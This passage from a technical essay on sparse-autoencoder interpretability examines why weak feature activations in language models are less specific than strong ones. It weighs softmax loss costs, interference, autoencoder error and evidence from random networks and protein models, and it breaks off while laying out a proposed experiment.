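A weak activation may have almost no effect on what the model predicts, even if it represents something real, such as mild anger. This could be another reason weak activations are harder to interpret. A feature shifts the logits roughly in proportion to its activation, and softmax exponentiates the shift, so a weak activation barely changes the probability of most tokens. A mistake at that strength adds very little to the loss, so training does little to correct it. Researchers have suggested this explanation informally, but the evidence for each step comes from separate work, and some steps have much better support than others.

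### From activation to probability

Suppose a feature with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_k$ to the logit of token $k$, where $w_k$ is the feature's logit weight for that token. If the token would have probability $p_k$ without the feature, softmax changes this to

$$p'_k=\frac{p_k\,e^{a w_k}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{a w_j}}$$

If the original probabilities were already correct, the feature can only make the predictions worse. When the next token is $k$, the loss rises by $\log(p_k/p'_k)$. On average, the increase is

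$$C(a)=\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{aw}\big]-a\,\mathbb{E}[w]\;\approx\;\frac{a^2}{2}\,\text{Var}(w)$$

where the mean and variance of $w$ weight each token by its original probability. $C(a)$ is the KL divergence between the original and changed probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The approximation has no term proportional to $a$, so halving a small activation cuts its cost to about a quarter.

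Suppose the lighthouse feature is falsely active on a text about harbours, where the word "beacon" should have a probability of 0.001. The feature has a logit weight of 1 for "beacon" and 0 for every other token.

| Activation | Odds of "beacon" multiplied by | New probability | Cost in nats | Cost from the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
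| 10 | 22,026 | 0.96 | 3.1 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the activation by ten makes the penalty for the mistake more than 4,000 times as large. If the penalty grew with the square of the activation, it would be only 100 times as large. The quadratic approximation fails here because "beacon" starts with a low probability. Its logit can rise a long way before its probability becomes substantial, but further increases bring that probability close to 1.

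Any smooth loss is flat at its lowest point, so small departures from correct predictions increase it very little, whatever function produces the predictions. Softmax adds the steep rise in loss beyond this flat region when the favoured token is rare.

In a million tokens, the lighthouse feature has 520 activations below 1. If all of them were false, with an activation of 0.5 and the same effect on "beacon", together they would add about 0.08 nats to the loss. One false activation of 9.5 would add 2.7 nats. Correcting one strong mistake could therefore reduce the loss more than correcting every weak one.

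### The cost in a perfectly trained model

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a version of this result for steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Their direction is the average activity on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. For a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, adding the direction with strength $\alpha$ raises the loss by

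$$\Delta\text{CE}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\text{Var}_j\big(M(Z)\big)\,\alpha^2+o(\alpha^2)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is how common context $j$ is, and $M(z)$ is the average log probability of token $z$ in texts with the concept minus its average in texts without it. $M$ has the same role as the logit weight. The variance is over next tokens $Z$ in context $j$. The term $o(\alpha^2)$ is negligible next to $\alpha^2$ when the steering is weak.

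The simplified model has no attention or layer normalisation, and each of its contexts contains only one concept. However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the loss of eleven real language models on a million tokens of web text, and in all of them the curve of loss against steering strength was U-shaped around zero. Under very strong steering, the loss stopped rising because layer normalisation rescales the activity, so the output depends almost entirely on the added direction.

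They also found that the probability of most individual tokens rises with steering strength and then falls, while a few tokens keep gaining. To see why in the lighthouse example, suppose the feature also has a logit weight of 0.5 for "harbour", which has a probability of 1% when the feature is off. As the activation increases, that probability rises to about 14% near an activation of 7, then drops to about 6% at 10 and below 1% at 15, because "beacon" takes up more of the total probability. At high activations, the output contains fewer different words, which makes the feature's effect easier to describe.

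These results concern steering, in which researchers add a direction to activity that already contains everything required for the model's predictions. A feature's natural activation helps the model predict well, so removing it can make the predictions worse.

### When a weak activation helps

Suppose the true probabilities of the next token are $q_k$ and the model would predict $p_k$ without the feature. The feature changes the expected loss by

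$$\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{aw}\big]-a\,\mathbb{E}_q[w]\;\approx\; a\big(\mathbb{E}_p[w]-\mathbb{E}_q[w]\big)+\frac{a^2}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(w)$$

The subscripts show which probabilities the averages use. If the feature favours tokens to which the model would otherwise give too little probability, the first term is negative and lowers the loss. For a small enough activation, this reduction is larger than the increase from the squared term, so even a very weak activation can be useful.

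In the original version of the example, only "beacon" has a nonzero logit weight. We now assume that its true probability is 0.01 instead of 0.001 in some texts. The next table compares how much an activation improves the prediction on one of these texts with how much the same activation worsens it on a text where 0.001 was correct.

| Activation | Gain where needed | Cost where not needed | False activations that cancel one true one |
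|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.000005 | 173 |
| 1 | 0.0083 | 0.0007 | 12 |
| 2.3 | 0.0141 | 0.0066 | 2 |

An activation of about 2.3 gives "beacon" the correct probability. By 4, the model assigns the word so much probability that it would predict better with the feature off. The feature can reach 10, so the ideal activation here is weak, which shows that a weak activation can be the right size for its context.

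The last column links softmax to specificity by giving the lowest specificity at which the feature still lowers the loss overall. At an activation of 2.3, at least 32% of the feature's activations must be on texts that need it. At 1, 8% is enough, and at 0.1, less than 1%. A feature can therefore lower the loss even if most of its weak activations are wrong, but at higher activations, fewer mistakes are enough to cancel the benefit. The exact percentages depend on the invented probabilities. Training would still favour a feature that made fewer mistakes, but removing the mistaken weak activations would lower the loss only slightly.

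Weak mistakes increase the loss much more when the token is already likely. If a token's probability is correctly 0.5 and the feature raises its logit by 1, the probability becomes 0.73 and the expected loss rises by 0.12 nats. This is almost as much as the rise from an activation of 5 when "beacon" started at 0.001. This could matter for the token "fr", which Bricken and colleagues discuss. Their base64 feature should favour "fr" because it can appear in base64 strings, but "fr" is also a common abbreviation for French. They think it makes sense for the model to be cautious about raising its logit, because the token may already be fairly likely for another reason.

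Small mistakes can also add up when they favour the same token. If ten features are falsely active at 1 and each favours a different token whose probability is 0.001, together they raise the loss by about 0.007 nats. If all ten favour "beacon", they raise its logit by 10 and the loss by 3.1 nats. Interference might produce such a group if the direction for harbours overlaps with several features that favour similar words. Training would then put strong pressure on the model to reduce the combined mistake, though each activation would look harmless on its own.

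A feature also has small effects on many words unrelated to its concept. Bricken and colleagues compared the Arabic features from their two networks and found that both strongly favoured Arabic tokens, but their weights for most other tokens were close to zero and largely unrelated to each other. They suspect that these small weights come from superposition and that the model would do better without them. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared formula is exact, and they add 0.005 nats to the loss at an activation of 1 and 0.5 nats at 10. This happens even when the activation is correct, so training should favour smaller stray effects in features that often reach high activations.

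### Whether larger activations have larger effects

The calculations assume that a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues consider this assumption well founded for their one-layer model, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, because nothing else lies between the features and the logits. They conclude that interpreting the large activations correctly matters most.

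For deeper models, they offer only heuristic reasons, such as the many linear paths through a network. They say the claim must hold for sufficiently small activations, because a continuous network's output can't jump when its activity changes by a tiny amount, but they acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument. Continuity means that an effect disappears as the activation approaches zero, but an activation of 4 could still have about as large an effect as one of 8, since later layers could respond at 4 and then saturate.

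Layer normalisation creates an exception even near the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that have little direct effect on the logits. They increase the norm of the model's activation vector, and layer normalisation compensates by shrinking everything else in it. If this reduces the logit gap between two tokens from 4 to 3.6, the probability of the more likely token falls from 98.2% to 97.3%, assuming only those two are possible. The model becomes less confident, but the same token remains the most likely. Someone who looked only at the neuron's logit weights might conclude that it did nothing.

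This effect is also tiny for weak activations. Lists in the Pythia layer mentioned earlier typically have length 28. Adding a component of length 1 at right angles to such a list shrinks its other components by 0.06%, and adding one of length 10 shrinks them by about 6%. So these neurons don't follow the assumption about logits, but their smallest contributions still have the least effect.

Two features with similar activations and similar direct effects on the logits can have very different effects on the output. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic compared two features that were active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. Both came from a transcoder whose features can act on several later layers. Both activated most strongly on examples about green in computer code, and both raised the logits of words related to green. When the researchers reversed one feature's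 effect, the model answered "Red" instead of "Green", but reversing the other's effect didn't change the answer.

The feature that changed the answer was connected to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second feature was connected to later features for writing colours as six-digit codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and reversed the second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

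To test whether these connections could predict a feature's effects more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

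| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and the tokens whose logits it raises most | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The logit effects added very little. This is a preliminary result from ten groups, and even the best score is closer to random than to perfect. It also compares different features rather than different activations of one feature. But it weakens any argument based on estimating an activation's effect on predictions from its direct effect on the logits. A weak activation in the middle of a network might have a large effect on predictions if it turns on a strong feature in a later layer.

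### Where the response stays flat

Experiments that push a network's activity away from its normal state suggest that such amplification isn't typical. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) measured how the model's output changed as its activity moved further in a given direction. The KL divergence stayed almost flat at first, then rose roughly linearly.

The flat part is difficult to interpret because KL divergence starts flat for any smooth network. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found a similar shape when the change was made just before the logits, where no later layers could dampen it. The output changed abruptly only after more than 40% of the original activity had been replaced. The paper suggests that KL divergence itself, or possibly softmax, may produce the step. The "beacon" example has the same shape, with an effect close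 to zero at an activation of 1 and above 3 nats at 10.

A flat response to small changes also appears in measurements that don't use softmax. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed the activations in an early layer of Gemma 2 9B and measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved. As the change grew, this distance stayed small at first and then rose, whereas in a purely linear network it would grow in proportion to the change. The layers in between must therefore have dampened small changes.

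They also tested whether the model treats feature directions differently from mixtures of them. They turned the activity towards one direction, towards another, or towards a mixture of the two, while keeping its length constant. For each, they found the smallest turn that pushed the response past a threshold, and fitted the results to

$$R(\mathbf{v})=F\Big(\sum_i s_i\,|v_i|^p\Big)$$

where $v_i$ is the size of the change along direction $i$, $s_i$ is the model's sensitivity to that direction, and $F$ is a function of the sum. If all directions are equally sensitive and $p=2$, only the total length of the change matters. If $p$ is above 2, a change concentrated in one feature has a larger effect than a change of the same length spread over several.

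The average $p$ was 2.28 for pairs of directions from a sparse autoencoder, 2.42 for directions that contrasted concepts such as male and female, and between 2.03 and 2.05 for the three control groups, which included random directions. The result for contrasting concepts held in six models, but the researchers tested autoencoder directions only in Gemma, using 33 of the most active features. In a toy network whose true features they knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as they tilted the directions away from those features. They therefore think imperfect directions made the values in real models too low.

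The difference between $p=2$ and $p=2.3$ would be modest for two features but larger for many. Suppose a hundred features are each active at 1, and their directions are at right angles and the network is equally sensitive to each. Their combined effect equals that of one feature active at 10 if $p=2$, at 7.4 if $p=2.3$, and at 4.6 if $p=3$. This calculation goes well beyond the data, because the formula was fitted to pairs of features, but it shows how a network could limit the damage from many weak false activations without weakening its response to a strong one.

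Such filtering would make false weak activations less harmful, so training would do less to remove them. It could also suppress true weak activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim are cautious about calling this filtering error correction, because the network might be robust to small changes for another reason. The network might also pull unfamiliar activity back towards the kind it usually produces, without treating individual features specially. In either case, softmax isn't the only reason that small changes have little effect.

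### Effects that are easier to read when stronger

When Bricken and colleagues turned off the Arabic feature, the model's predictions changed more where the feature had been strongly active than where its activation was about half as large. Because the model has only one layer, each change came from the feature's activation at that token and not at earlier ones. If a full activation adds 6 to the logit of an Arabic token, it multiplies the token's odds by 403, while half the activation adds 3 and multiplies them by 20. The experiment supports the claim that larger activations have larger effects, but it didn't compare them with very weak activations.

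Paulo and colleagues studied a wider range of effects by artificially strengthening features. For each feature, they took passages that activate it, ended each passage at the first token where the feature was active, and added the feature's direction from that token onwards. They adjusted the strength of the addition until the average KL divergence between the normal and changed predictions reached a chosen value. A language model then described the effect based on which tokens had become more likely.

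To test the description, they had the original model continue other passages for up to eight tokens, with and without the push. The score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{description}\mid\text{changed text})-\log P(\text{description}\mid\text{normal text})\big]$$

where the probabilities come from another language model. A high score means that the description fits the changed text much better than the normal text.

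Scores were higher for stronger interventions. In the "beacon" example, if the probability stayed the same at each step, the word would appear in 0.8% of eight-token samples without the feature, about 2% with an activation of 1, and 67% with an activation of 5. A small effect can therefore be consistent but almost impossible to see in a short sample. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly point out that steering experiments can miss changes in the probabilities of rare words when they count how often a concept appears in generated text.

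Paulo and colleagues warn that a very strong intervention can be trivially easy to interpret because it forces the model to produce the same output every time, so they compared features at the same KL divergence. Features of an autoencoder with random weights had uninterpretable effects even at matched strength, so a large effect isn't always easy to describe. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output.

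Despite these results, natural weak activations may still have clear meanings. In a one-layer model, a weak activation of the lighthouse feature would also favour "beacon", but too slightly for a reader to notice. Features with poor descriptions of their inputs also tended to have slightly more interpretable effects on the output, so an activation that looks like a mistake in its text can still affect the next word in an understandable way.

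### The autoencoder's training doesn't use the outputs

Even if these arguments are right about the model, they don't apply directly to the autoencoder, because its training loss doesn't use the model's predictions. If the autoencoder gives the lighthouse feature a false activation of 0.6, this doesn't affect the model's output unless researchers feed the reconstruction back into the model. Such mistakes persist because they add little to the squared error in the autoencoder's own loss, not because of softmax.

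Softmax can influence the features indirectly by shaping the activity the autoencoder learns from. Training may leave small amounts of interference in the language model because they barely affect its predictions. An accurate autoencoder would then reproduce some of this interference as weak activations. This could help explain why the Arabic features in Bricken and colleagues' two networks differed in specificity at activations between 0 and 1. If training does little to correct weak activations, chance could leave more mistakes in one network than in the other. But the researchers also trained a separate autoencoder on each network, which alone could have caused the difference.

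*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* compared ordinary autoencoders with ones trained to preserve the model's outputs. It took the difference between the original activity and the reconstruction and gradually made it larger. For ordinary autoencoders, the effect on the output was close to that of a random baseline. For those trained on outputs, the effect stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, even though their reconstructions of the activity were generally less accurate. Training on outputs had left large errors where they did little harm. This supports the idea that training tolerates errors that have little effect on the output, but it concerns whole reconstruction errors rather than weak activations of individual features.

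The explanation also predicts that the decline in interpretability should depend on how much a feature affects the output. If two features have the same range of activations, the one whose weak activations change the predictions more should have fewer false ones. If weak activations are just as hard to interpret in networks that don't predict tokens, token softmax can't be necessary for the decline. Small mistakes could still add little to the loss in those networks, because any smooth loss is flat at its minimum.

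## How the explanations are tested, within and across models

Researchers can test the explanations by changing one thing at a time and checking what happens to the weak activations. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. "Decline" means the fall in specificity from strong activations to weak ones. The two rows about seeds, the random starting points for training, show whether the mismatched weak activations fall on the same tokens as before. If two explanations have the same entry for a test, that test can't distinguish between them.

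| What changes | Choice of examples | Interference | Autoencoder error | Degree or confidence | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions use examples of every strength | Decline goes | Decline stays | Decline stays | Decline shrinks | Decline stays |
| Larger or better autoencoder, same network | Decline stays | Decline stays | Decline shrinks | Decline stays | Decline stays |
| New autoencoder seed, same network | Same tokens | Same tokens | Different tokens | Same tokens | Same tokens |
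| New network seed | Same tokens | Different tokens | Different tokens | Same tokens | Different tokens |
| Random weights instead of trained ones | Decline stays | Decline stays | Decline stays | Decline goes | Decline goes |
| Output that isn't a choice of token | Decline stays | Decline stays | Decline stays | Decline stays | Decline goes |

Broader feature descriptions would shrink the decline in interpretability from strong to weak activations if weak activations mark less central examples, but not if they indicate uncertainty. If the softmax explanation is right, the decline should disappear in a random network. No training has removed the strong mistakes there, so there is no reason for strong activations to be more reliable than weak ones.

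The interference and softmax explanations have the same entries in the first four rows. They are hard to separate because interference could cause the small mistakes and softmax could explain why training doesn't remove them.

Paulo and colleagues tested the first row's explanation by comparing descriptions, and the decline shrank but did not disappear. The choice of examples therefore seems to explain part of the decline, and the remaining rows cover other possible causes.

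### A second network and a second autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer networks on the same data from different seeds, then trained an autoencoder on each, using activity from different tokens. They matched each feature in the first autoencoder to the feature in the second whose activations correlated most with its own over about 41 million tokens. The correlation was 0.91 for the Arabic feature, 0.92 for the DNA and Hebrew features, and 0.85 for the base64 feature, all above the median of 0.72 for all features. The median for neurons was 0.46.

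The second Arabic feature was more specific than the first at activations between 0 and 1. Some of the first feature's mismatches are therefore probably particular to its run, because Arabic script, the training data and the test don't make them inevitable. But the network and the autoencoder both changed, so the comparison can't show which one caused those mismatches. Any mismatches that the two features share could still have a common cause.

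A correlation of 0.91 gives little information about weak activations, because the strong ones dominate it. Suppose the lighthouse feature had the same activation strengths in a second run, but every activation below 1 fell on a different token. More than half of the active tokens would be different, yet the correlation between the runs would still be about 0.98. If every activation below 2 (73% of all activations) fell on a different token, the correlation would be about 0.89.

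Checking whether the two runs make the same weak mistakes would be more informative. In the invented example for Arabic script, the feature was weakly active on 150 of the 998,700 tokens that weren't Arabic. If two runs each made 150 such mistakes independently, they would share about 0.02 on average (150²/998,700). Even ten shared mistakes would be strong evidence of a common cause.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one so that the average cosine similarity between partners was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.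 Only 42% of the features were shared. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

So a large part of what an autoencoder learns depends on its seed, even when the network is the same. Features that recurred in more autoencoders also tended to have descriptions that better predicted where the features were active. This fits the idea that autoencoder error makes features harder to interpret, although many features found in only one run also scored well. One of these, a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865.

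These scores cover all activation strengths together, so they don't show whether interpretability declines more gently for recurring features. Versions of a recurring feature can also differ enough to affect weak activations. A cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 46 degrees apart, and in the earlier lighthouse example a 10-degree tilt was enough to produce false weak activations.

To apply the third row of the table, a researcher would check whether the shared features' weak mismatches recur. If they don't, the autoencoder is the likely cause. Recurring mismatches are harder to interpret because some autoencoder errors are systematic. For example, an autoencoder with too low a limit on active features tends to mix correlated concepts, and a new seed wouldn't change which concepts are correlated.

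### Shuffled and random networks

Randomizing a network's weights removes what it has learned but leaves its size, shape and the text it reads unchanged. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their trained network and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled network's activity. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense.

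In the automated test that predicts activations from a description, features of the shuffled network had a higher median score than those of the trained one, because the shuffled network had so many single-token features, which are trivial to describe and score. Its other features scored about as poorly as polysemantic neurons and worse than the comparable features of the trained network. Human scoring also favoured the trained network, partly because raters gave points for sensible effects on the logits, which random weights don't produce.

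The researchers didn't publish the shuffled network's scores by activation strength, but they noted that its single-token features were active on the same token even in the weakest intervals. If the concept is simply that token, specificity doesn't decline. Training an autoencoder therefore doesn't always make specificity decline with activation strength. These features may be an especially easy case, though, because activity in a one-layer network with random weights probably depends mostly on the current token.

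*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison in larger networks, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and autoencoders that kept 32 features active per token. Some of the random networks had weights drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others had Pythia's initial weights. As a control, the researchers also tested the trained network with the list of numbers for each input token replaced by fresh noise every time the token appeared.

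For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and scored their descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The score is the chance that a correct marking ranks above a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the scores for the trained and random networks were further apart.

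In the 2023 study of a one-layer network, automated scores separated trained from random weights in the test on logits, where the trained network's median was 0.74 and the shuffled network's was 0.5, the chance level. They did not in the test on activations, where the shuffled network had the higher median. Heap and colleagues write that the study did find a separation, but this is true only of the logit test, so its results are closer to theirs than they suggest.

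The features themselves differed. In the random networks, each feature's top-activating examples tended to involve only one or very few tokens, at every layer. In the trained networks, they involved a wider variety of tokens in later layers, and some features that responded to many tokens still had good descriptions. An average score doesn't show this difference because a feature for the word "tasks" can score as well as one for a complicated idea.

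An average score also hides any decline from strong to weak activations. If scores fell by the same amount in both networks, the cause would have to be something that doesn't depend on learning, such as the text, the autoencoder or the scoring. If they fell only in the trained network, that would support explanations based on what the network learned. The researcher would have to compare features that respond to a similar variety of tokens, since scores for single-token features may not decline in either network.

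There is a simple reason to expect interference in random networks. If the activity is $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists the strengths of the concepts and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The strengths stay the same, but each concept has a new direction. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some of the new directions must overlap. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may produce describable features because they pass on structure already in the text. They also found signs that a random network with a nonlinear step can make its input look sparser than it was, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

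### Proteins and images

Boltz-1 predicts the structure of molecules rather than the next token, so a softmax over tokens can't cause any decline in how interpretable its features are at weaker activations. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* studied features from the middle of the model, using proteins with 196,175 amino acids in total. Each amino acid has a known identity, so it is easy to check whether a feature for glutamine, for instance, is active on glutamine.

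The study normally counts a feature as active only above 60% of its maximum. For two features, it also reports specificity at a 15% cutoff. The table also includes sensitivity.

| | Glutamine feature | Leucine feature |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity above 60% of maximum | 65% | 100% |
| Specificity above 15% of maximum | 8% | 67% |
| Sensitivity above 60% of maximum | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity above 15% of maximum | about 50% | about 50% |

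Both features become less specific at weaker activations, but the leucine feature's weak activations are still mostly on leucine. The glutamine feature's specificity of 8% is less than twice what a feature active at random would have, since glutamine makes up about 4.3% of the amino acids in the data. At the lower cutoff, the glutamine feature is active on roughly a quarter of all the amino acids.

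This is good evidence that a decline can occur without token softmax, though two features are too few to tell how common it is. The wider form of the softmax argument isn't affected, because small mistakes add little loss near the minimum of any smooth loss function. The choice of examples may also contribute to the decline. The study chose each feature's amino acid from its activations above 60% of the maximum, and a different concept might have fitted the weak activations better. A language model described the glutamine feature as active on runs of glutamine in disordered regions, the parts of a protein without a fixed shape. If the feature's weak activations mark disordered regions in general, they would count as mismatches even though they have a meaning.

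The published scores for the study's intruder trials are averages over the deciles, so they don't separate strong activations from weak ones, even though the trials look like a more direct test. Scores for separate deciles might also add little to the specificity figures, because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, relied heavily on which amino acids were highlighted. It was right in 34.3% of trials, while a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3%. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other examples, the judge did no better than guessing. Researchers would need to match intruders in this way in every trial to find out whether weak activations share a biological context.

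A faulty test can also hide a decline. On features for single amino acids, which should have been easy, the judge scored 17% when its answers were limited to 16 tokens and 97% when the limit was 512. A judge that fails on everything would show no difference between strong and weak activations, so finding no decline is convincing only if the test works on features with a known meaning.

The study also compared autoencoders trained from three seeds. Among 98 features that were strongly active mainly on one amino acid, those that tracked it better across their whole activation range tended to have closer matches in the other autoencoders (rank correlation 0.68). Autoencoder error could explain this if seed-dependent features have less reliable weak activations. But common and simple concepts may just be easier both to learn and to detect, and some features with poor matches were meaningful.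 For example, four features for zinc-binding sites all failed the study's stability test, although they were active 6 to 13 times as often on the histidines and cysteines at known zinc sites as on those two amino acids overall.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used human judges to test 767 units from nine vision models. A unit is an individual part of a network, such as a neuron. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

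When the two new images were also extreme cases, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder by using images with less extreme activations, and write that interpretability "breaks down dramatically". Seeing only extreme examples evidently teaches people much less about the rest of a unit's range than about its extremes.

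This isn't quite the same as a decline in specificity, because harder pairs also differ less in activation. If a unit perfectly measured how much of an image was grass, people would find it easy to compare a lawn with a bathroom and hard to compare two gardens, even though the unit meant the same thing at every strength. The units also weren't autoencoder features and may have been polysemantic. Although these models don't predict tokens, image classifiers normally use softmax over their class labels, so the protein result is better evidence that softmax isn't needed.

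### Model size, layer and autoencoder type

Neither larger models nor more training data made the units in the vision experiment easier to interpret. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. The units in GoogLeNet, an older network, were at least as easy to interpret as those in the newer ones. The lack of improvement with size is surprising if larger networks need less overlap between concepts, but they may use the extra room to store more concepts.

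In the Pythia models, by contrast, Heap and colleagues found that description scores rose with model size. But scores rose for the random networks too, so learning can't be the whole reason. The autoencoders were also larger for larger models, which may have produced narrower features that were easier to describe. Scores tended to fall in later layers for trained and random networks alike in the models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters, but not in the model with 1 billion.

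These comparisons all use average scores, and a larger model could have a higher average but the same decline from strong to weak activations. Researchers could compare layers with the intruder test from Paulo and Belrose, who kept the procedure the same across autoencoders trained at layers 9, 15, 21 and 27 of SmolLM2 135M. The softmax explanation makes its clearest prediction for layer 27, where a feature's effect on the logits is most direct.

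If autoencoder error makes weak activations harder to interpret than strong ones, a better autoencoder should narrow the gap, but average description scores don't seem sensitive enough to detect this. In Pythia 1B, Heap and colleagues tried a very small autoencoder with four active features per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than the standard version's, but its features scored about as well.

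In GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activation shared more features across seeds than TopK autoencoders, which fix the number of active features. Overlap between seeds fell with more active features in a TopK autoencoder and with more features in total, and rose with longer training. If mistakes peculiar to one run cause the decline in interpretability from strong to weak activations, the decline should be steeper in TopK autoencoders than in ReLU ones of similar size and sparsity. However, ReLU autoencoders can also leave very faint activations on many tokens, which might make their decline steeper instead.

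Comparing types of autoencoder by decile is misleading. Suppose a JumpReLU autoencoder learned the same lighthouse feature but set every activation below 1 to zero. Of the 1,000 active tokens, 480 would remain, and the lowest decile would consist of 48 tokens just above 1, which were in the sixth decile of the original version. The score for the lowest decile would probably rise, although none of the remaining activations had changed. To avoid this, researchers should compare the same tokens or the same activation strengths in both versions, and report how many activations the threshold removed.

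Researchers also need to test explanations on texts where the feature is inactive, because a description that is too broad can score well in every activation decile. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did this for autoencoders made up of several smaller ones, measuring detection for 1,000 random features at each level of activation and separately on texts where the features were inactive.

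### Artificial data with known concepts

When researchers generate artificial data, they choose the concepts and their directions, so they know which activations are false. Heap and colleagues generated data with 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, with about five concepts present at a time. For each true direction, they found the closest direction the autoencoder had learned, then averaged the cosine similarities. With enough features and a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoder recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

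An average cosine near 1 isn't enough to show that weak activations are correct, however. Two directions 10 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.985. It would be better to examine each feature's reading, which artificial data allows researchers to split exactly into its sources:

$$\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,z_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)\,z_j$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the direction the encoder measures for feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the true direction of concept $j$, and $z_j$ is the strength of concept $j$. The sum is the part of the reading that comes from other concepts.

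This sum includes unavoidable interference and autoencoder error. To separate them, a researcher could train a linear detector for concept $i$ using the correct answers. If the autoencoder's feature activated weakly by mistake 150 times per million tokens, and the detector made 60 such mistakes at the same sensitivity, overlap between the concepts would account for about 60 and the autoencoder for the other 90. Researchers can't separate the two this cleanly in real networks, because nobody knows all the concepts in them.

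Artificial data can also show that the decline doesn't require softmax. The earlier bell-curve illustration produced a steep decline for a rare concept, although nothing in it was trained to predict tokens. Interference is therefore enough in principle to cause a decline. Testing whether softmax makes the decline steeper in a trained language model requires changing how the model is trained.

### An experiment to separate softmax from interference

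One possible experiment is to train four small language models (the students) to imitate the logits of a larger one (the teacher). All four students would have one layer and read the same text in the same order, but they would differ in two ways.

Two of the students would turn their logits into probabilities with softmax, and training would penalise the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities. The other two would train without softmax, and their penalty would be the squared difference between their logits and the teacher's, after subtracting the average logit from each set. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would have zero loss under either penalty, so only the loss for mistakes would differ.

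That difference is large for weak mistakes. In the earlier example where "beacon" should have a probability of 0.001, a false activation of 10 adds 3.1 nats to the loss under softmax, and a false activation of 1 adds 0.0007. If the squared penalty is scaled to be the same for the strong mistake, it is 0.031 for the weak one, about 44 times as much as under softmax. Training without softmax should therefore do much more to reduce weak mistakes.

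Within each pair, one student would have 512 neurons and the other 4,096, to give concepts more room and reduce overlap. The wider network might fill that room with more concepts, so the researcher would have to check that overlap fell. One way would be to compare each feature's encoder and decoder directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that these tend to differ more when the feature's direction is more similar to another feature's. If all features' directions were at right angles, the two would ideally be identical. In a replication published alongside Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between encoder and decoder directions in another one-layer model. A clearly higher value in the wide students than in the narrow ones would suggest that the extra neurons had reduced interference.

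The researcher would train the same type of autoencoder on every student, with the same number of features and several seeds, and use concepts that a program can recognise, such as Arabic script. The researcher would mainly count false activations below a tenth of the feature's maximum, per million tokens, at equal sensitivity. Suppose the narrow student with softmax has 150 of these per million tokens. These invented figures show the pattern each explanation predicts.

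| Cause of false weak activations | Softmax, narrow | Softmax, wide | No softmax, narrow | No softmax, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
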